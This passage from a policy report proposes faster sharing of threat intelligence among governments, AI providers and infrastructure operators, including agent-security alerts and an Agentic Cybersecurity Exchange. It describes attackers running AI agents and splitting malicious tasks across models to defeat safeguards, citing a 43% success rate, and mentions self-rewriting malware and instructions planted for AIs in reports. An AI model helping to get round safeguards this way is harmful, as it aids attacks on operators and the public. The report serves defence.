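The release model allows a rough comparison of the two reforms. For the durable source in the example, the value was 4.95. If officials learn to write warnings that hide their sources better, so that a source survives a public release with probability 0.4 instead of 0.2, the value rises to 6.12. Now suppose the wording stays the same, but officials can also share over a classified network, and the source survives that sharing with probability 0.7.

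| Reform | Value of the source |
|---|---|
| None | 4.95 |
| Better public wording | 6.12 |
| Classified network that delivers 40% of the benefit of a public release | 5.05 |
| Classified network that delivers 90% of the benefit | 8.82 |

The two reforms are equally good if the network delivers about 62% of the benefit. These survival rates are guesses, but they show why the choice between the reforms should differ by sector. CRISP already covers the utilities that serve most Americans, so a network for the electricity industry could plausibly deliver that much. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small, and a network could reach only a fraction of them.

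Knake (2019) later took a view compatible with this division, telling Congress that unclassified programmes, commercial products and the ISACs together meet most companies' needs, and presenting the classified network as a separate project. The government should therefore spend first on faster, better-worded public warnings and build classified networks only for sectors dominated by a few companies.

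Neither reform corrects agencies' incentive to withhold intelligence. An inspector general with access to the classified files could publish how many urgent tearline requests each agency received, how many it refused, and its median response time. The inspector general could also review a sample of attacks each year to check whether an agency had held a warning that would have helped the victim, and tell the victim if the secret no longer needed protection.

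## Faster sharing among governments, AI companies and operators

AI companies, like intelligence agencies, have evidence that operators cannot see. When an agent uses a commercial model, the model's provider has a record of the attackers' instructions, the commands the model proposed and the account billed for the usage. The victim has only the traces that the commands left on its machines.

| Organisation | What it may see | What it usually misses |
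|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Instructions to the model, its answers, the account and the payments | Whether the commands worked; anything the attackers did with other models |
| Cloud company | Rented machines, their traffic and their computing load | What a customer's programs are for |
| Operator | Sign-ins, commands and changed files | Which model is behind them; other victims |
| Intelligence agency | The attackers' own messages, if it monitors them | Groups that it does not monitor |

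The AI company whose model an attacker uses may see the attack first, because agents often research a target before touching its systems. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic could see about 30 targets at once because the group ran its agents on Anthropic's models alone. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect later attackers to avoid that mistake by spreading their work across several models, cloud companies and tools.

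### One campaign, several providers

Attackers can already split their work between AI models. In one campaign against Fortinet firewalls, they used DeepSeek for reconnaissance and Claude for the harder work of assessing weaknesses and running attack tools. Splitting a task can also defeat a model's safeguards. A capable, cautious model solves a difficult problem that looks harmless, and a less cautious one does the openly malicious part. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers split the writing of malicious code between Llama 70B, an open-weight model, and Claude 3 Opus. The researchers succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 3% when they used one model alone. Both models are now old, but the method doesn't depend on them.

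Each provider then has only weak evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and that each provider has noticed a sign that is 20 times as common among attackers' accounts as among others. Suppose also that matching activity in a victim's logs is 100 times as common when the accounts belong to an attacker. Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

| Evidence | Probability that the customer is an attacker |
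|---|---|
| A sign at one provider | 0.02% |
| Signs at two providers | 0.4% |
| Signs at three providers | 7% |
| Signs at three providers and a match in a victim's logs | 89% |

No provider would close an account on a probability of 0.02%, but a probability of 89% would justify at least suspending it. The calculation assumes that the signs are independent and that the providers know the accounts belong to the same customer. The second assumption is harder to meet, because an attacker can use a different name and payment card at each company. Providers might match the accounts by timing, or by finding one model's output in the instructions to another. Mittelsteadt and colleagues call this matching an open research problem.

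### A standard for agent security alerts

Defenders cannot easily act on the warnings about misuse that AI companies publish. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 appeared about two months after the company detected the group, and OpenAI publishes its reports every few months. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that the reports often name a product, such as Gemini or Claude Code, without the model version. The reports also tend to leave out how the attackers got around the safeguards. Some companies warn unnamed partners before publication but choose the partners themselves, so other likely victims are not warned in time.

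The proposed standard would set common definitions, such as what counts as an "AI agent" and how to describe the degree of automation in an attack. It would also set expectations for how quickly providers publish alerts and whom they notify directly. Each alert would come in one version for people and another for software. It would list the affected systems, the severity and the available defences, as security bulletins normally do. The provider would add the exact models involved, the software that coordinated the agents, the tricks that defeated the safeguards and any other agents the attackers hijacked.

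The standard gives most weight to evidence that attackers find hard to change.

| Evidence | Example | How easily an agent can change it | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | An internet address or file hash | Within seconds | Low |
| Behavioural signs | An unusual chain of otherwise ordinary actions | It has to change the logic of the attack | Included, though methods are immature |
| Tool use | A recognisable pattern of calls to a scanning program | Few tools may suit the job | High |
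| TTPs | Taking over the account system before spreading | Some steps are necessary to reach the goal | Highest |

In 2025, Google documented PROMPTFLUX, a malicious program designed to ask Gemini to rewrite its entire source code every hour. A file hash from one victim would therefore be useless an hour later, but the program would still have to contact Gemini to get its new code. Many attacks leave no malicious file. CrowdStrike found no malware in 79% of the attacks it detected in 2025, because the attackers used legitimate tools already on the victims' machines.

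The preference for TTPs is right for a bank with its own analysts, but many small operators have nobody who can turn a description of an attacker's methods into a search that software can run. Providers could do this once for everyone by attaching a detection rule to each alert. Sigma, an open format for such rules, already lets defenders use one rule with many brands of monitoring software.

Attackers can read public alerts too, but providers could reduce this risk by releasing the information in stages. They would first send the full details to other providers and the likely victims, then publish the TTPs after closing the attackers' accounts. The standard should limit the private stage to hours or days, because a longer one would again leave only favoured partners informed, as happens now.

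Mittelsteadt and colleagues want an industry group to write the standard quickly, before companies settle into their current practices. They suggest the Agentic AI Foundation, which maintains widely used technical standards for agents. Their alternative is the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, but it has few members, all of them American. An established body such as NIST, the US standards agency, could take over later. Nobody could force companies to comply, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues concede that the industry might adopt the standard unevenly or ignore it.

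The proposal also relies mainly on AI and cloud companies to issue the alerts. But in the Hugging Face break-in, the victim found the name of an OpenAI server, which it could have used to identify the agents' owner. Victims therefore need a simple way to send alerts in the same format.

### An Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange

Alerts describe attacks that somebody has already recognised. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange (ACE) to find campaigns that no single company can recognise. Its members would share signs of malicious agents, and the exchange would look for connections among them and warn those at risk. It would also coordinate disruption so that several providers could close an attacker's accounts at once, since attackers blocked by only one company could switch to another company's model.

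The ACE's members would be AI providers, including smaller ones, and cloud companies from many countries. Operators would not normally join, but would receive warnings through their sector's ISAC or their national response team. An ISAC exists mainly to protect its own members, whereas the ACE's members would have a duty to protect the public from attacks that pass through their services.

#### Sensors at the AI companies

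The exchange might copy part of CRISP, the electricity industry's monitoring programme. Members would install passive sensors where customers' programs connect to the members' models. The sensors would look for patterns such as one controller giving tasks to many agents, or tools being used in an unusual order. Unlike CRISP, which looks for attacks on its members, the exchange would look for attacks by its members' customers. The alternative, a shared network of decoys, would reveal much less about legitimate customers but would detect only agents that interacted with a decoy.

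Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that CRISP's success shows that members can overcome the legal and privacy obstacles. But an AI provider's records are more sensitive than a utility's traffic data, which weakens the comparison. Those records may include people's medical questions, companies' unpublished code and the model's reasoning about both.

Secure multi-party computation could limit what members reveal, because it lets several companies calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. For example, three providers could learn which internet addresses appear on all their lists of suspicious customers, and nothing about the rest. Exchanging hashed (scrambled) addresses would not protect them, because there are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses and any member could hash them all and look for matches. Secure multi-party computation takes more computing than exchanging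 hashes, and it finds connections only in data that the members have already agreed to compare.

#### The fraud exchange as a precedent

The model for the ACE is the Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched in 2024 to fight scams. It has grown from 40 million shared signals to more than 700 million, and about 60% were new to the organisations that received them, a far higher share than the defence industry pilot reportedly achieved. But scam websites are easy to describe and not embarrassing to report, whereas an AI company that reports an attack also reveals that its own safeguards failed. The number of signals also doesn't show how many scams the exchange prevented.

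#### Who would join and who would pay?

The exchange faces a difficult choice about whether to admit Chinese companies. Many ARTEX attackers used DeepSeek's models, so an exchange without Chinese companies would miss much of the activity it was built to find. If they joined, American companies might hesitate to share what they know about groups like GTG-1002. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest an inner tier of especially important members, modelled on the American banks' centre. This would protect sensitive cases but exclude some providers from them.

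They consider the United States the natural sponsor because most of the largest AI and cloud companies are there, but they also suggest other governments because of cuts to American cybersecurity programmes. The fraud exchange charges most of its members, and a similar fee could keep out organisations that most need the warnings. The ACE would also be an attractive target, since anyone who broke in could learn what defenders can detect.

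Antitrust and privacy law could also discourage companies from sharing, especially while Congress renews the 2015 information-sharing act for only a few months at a time. A small pilot would be the sensible start, to measure how many campaigns members find together that none had found alone, and how many innocent customers they flag. No version of the exchange would let members observe an open-weight model running on the attackers' own hardware.

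### What the US government has set up

#### The June 2026 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It covers early access to AI models, defensive tools for operators and a clearinghouse for software flaws.

Developers can voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The government and the developer then choose those partners together, partly to strengthen critical infrastructure. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order lets agencies share the assessments with AI developers and researchers but does not mention sharing them with operators.

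Operators could use part of these assessments without seeing anything secret. If the NSA's tests showed that a new model had halved the usual time an attack takes, a one-sentence public warning would let every operator adjust its containment thresholds. The British institute's public results on Zero Energy already serve this purpose.

The order also gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance that, among other things, make cybersecurity tools easier to obtain for state and local authorities and for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The tools can include the most capable AI models where appropriate. The order provides no new money for this, and its measures are subject to available funds.

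#### Gold Eagle

The order's clearinghouse became Gold Eagle, which the White House (2026) announced on 14 July. It receives reports of software flaws from government and industry, checks them and helps decide which to fix first. It is also supposed to stop different organisations from scanning for the same flaws. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places it in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA.

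On 14 August CISA announced software that screens incoming vulnerability reports and removes duplicates (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). A report that meets the requirements becomes a case in VINCE, the platform CISA already uses to coordinate disclosure. The people who found the flaw, the maker of the affected software and the coordinators can then prepare a fix before the public learns of the problem. Sorting reports matters more now that AI models can find the same flaw many times, but the maker still has to write and test the fix.

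Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but cannot order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). At the launch, the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data or which agency would run daily operations. Neither the order nor the launch announcement provides for sharing classified information with operators through the clearinghouse. The clearinghouse handles software flaws, so an operator may learn which software to repair but not who is about to attack.

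Companies also take a legal risk when they report. Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, cites a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that reporting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. A report creates a dated record that the bank knew of a weakness. If attackers exploited the weakness before the bank fixed it, customers who sued over the break-in would want that record.

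The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank flaws, but did not say how many. *Gold Eagle Initiative*, an account by the law firm McDonald Hopkins, noted that the system was not yet open for public use. No public figures appear to show how many flaws it has since helped to fix or how long the fixes took. Those figures, along with the share of reports that other programmes had missed, would help show whether Gold Eagle deserves its budget.

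#### ANCHOR-CI and the AI-ISAC

Operators and officials also need somewhere to talk. The Department of Homeland Security has replaced the partnership council it closed in March 2025 with new councils under the name ANCHOR-CI. The councils will be useful only if companies know which of their statements and documents can become public. Council meetings cannot happen fast enough to manage an attack that lasts hours, but members could use them to agree on release rules beforehand.

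The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share AI-related threat intelligence across critical infrastructure sectors. It is still being planned, and its stated aim does not specify whether members would receive classified reports. Mittelsteadt and colleagues think it could become the basis of an American ACE if legal differences between countries made a global one too difficult. They worry that companies would be reluctant to give their customers' chat logs to a government-led body, and that a broad remit and uncertain budgets would weaken it.

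### Ways to release intelligence in minutes

Most of the delay in earlier examples came from people deciding what to release and rewriting it. Computers can remove some of that work, and several methods for doing so are already in use.

**Machine-readable formats.** STIX is a standard format that gives each fact about a threat its own labelled field, and TAXII is a method for sending STIX data between computers. A firewall can load an address from a STIX message without anyone retyping it. CISA's free exchange, Automated Indicator Sharing, has used both since 2016, so the format is not the main obstacle to faster sharing. The exchange is of little use if the organisations with the best intelligence don't contribute. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the exchange fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, mainly because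 one federal agency stopped contributing.

**Automatic sanitising.** Automated Indicator Sharing also removes some personal information automatically. Military and intelligence agencies use filters called cross-domain guards to control what passes from a classified network to a less secret one. A guard works best on messages with fixed fields. It could pass on a server's address, the type of target and the recommended action, and delete the field that describes the source.

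Deleting that field does not help if the address alone would reveal the source. A guard cannot detect this from the message, so someone who knows the source has to set the rules beforehand.

**Agencies could agree on release rules in advance.** One rule could approve the automatic release of any classified address that also appears in a victim's logs or in a commercial threat feed, since the attackers could plausibly assume it came from that other source. A computer can check for a match in seconds, and addresses without a match would go to the duty officer. The Traffic Light Protocol is a simple release rule in daily use, but it governs how recipients pass on a message, not whether an agency may declassify it. No agency appears to have publicly described a rule that automatically releases secret indicators in this way.

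**AI-assisted declassification.** The US State Department has used machine learning to review diplomatic cables that were about 25 years old. It reported that the software agreed with human reviewers at least 97% of the time. This is useful for clearing old archives, but a mistake about a current source does more harm than one about a cable from the 1990s. A model that wrongly released 1% of threat reports could expose up to ten sources for every 1,000 reports it handled.

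A language model could safely do the narrower job of drafting the tearline as soon as an analyst finishes the report and marking the phrases most likely to reveal the source. A duty officer, who can read a draft in minutes, would still approve the release and be responsible for it. The model should not be able to send anything itself, because threat reports, like logs, can contain instructions that attackers planted for an AI to read.

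MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government and originally developed STIX, has proposed a shared working environment. Analysts from agencies and companies could examine the same evidence there instead of exchanging finished reports. A provider could ask an operator whether a command had worked, and an agency could add a warning at the right level of secrecy. The environment would suit campaigns too complicated for a list of indicators, but it would need strict limits on access because one stolen account could reveal several organisations' evidence.

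### Can small utilities use what they receive?

News of these schemes reaches small operators quickly. WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) summarised the launch for water utilities in a public notice two days later. Acting on a warning takes much longer, because a utility has to know whether it owns the affected equipment, find someone who can install the fix, and often stop a pump or a control system during the work.

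Michael Coe of the American Public Power Association, which represents local electric utilities, told S&P Global (2026) that the industry and government must be able to find and apply fixes as fast as AI models find flaws. Many local utilities cannot do that yet. The association runs a programme, with Department of Energy funding, that assesses utilities' office networks, industrial systems and security policies. Utilities will still need staff or contractors to fill the gaps that the assessments identify.

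Faster sharing could make things worse for a utility with one part-time technician. If the utility received five warnings a day and each took 20 minutes to read and check, the technician would spend nearly 12 hours a week on them before fixing anything. If only one warning in 50 concerned equipment the utility owns, a filter that compares each warning with its equipment list would cut this to about 14 minutes a week. The filter needs machine-readable warnings and an accurate equipment list, which many utilities probably lack.

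Mittelsteadt and colleagues identify the same problem in existing exchanges, where much of the data arrives in bulk with little analysis or context. They see public alerts as a partial answer, because small organisations can use them without joining anything. For the smallest utilities, even a good public alert may need to go instead to equipment suppliers and the contractors who look after several utilities. These suppliers and contractors could apply the machine-readable version for all their customers at once.

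The AI tools that the order promises local utilities could help if the government pays for that kind of shared service. A model could compare warnings with a utility's equipment and prepare instructions for the technician. Giving each utility its own account would help less, because somebody would still have to set up the model, check its advice and respond to its alarms at night.
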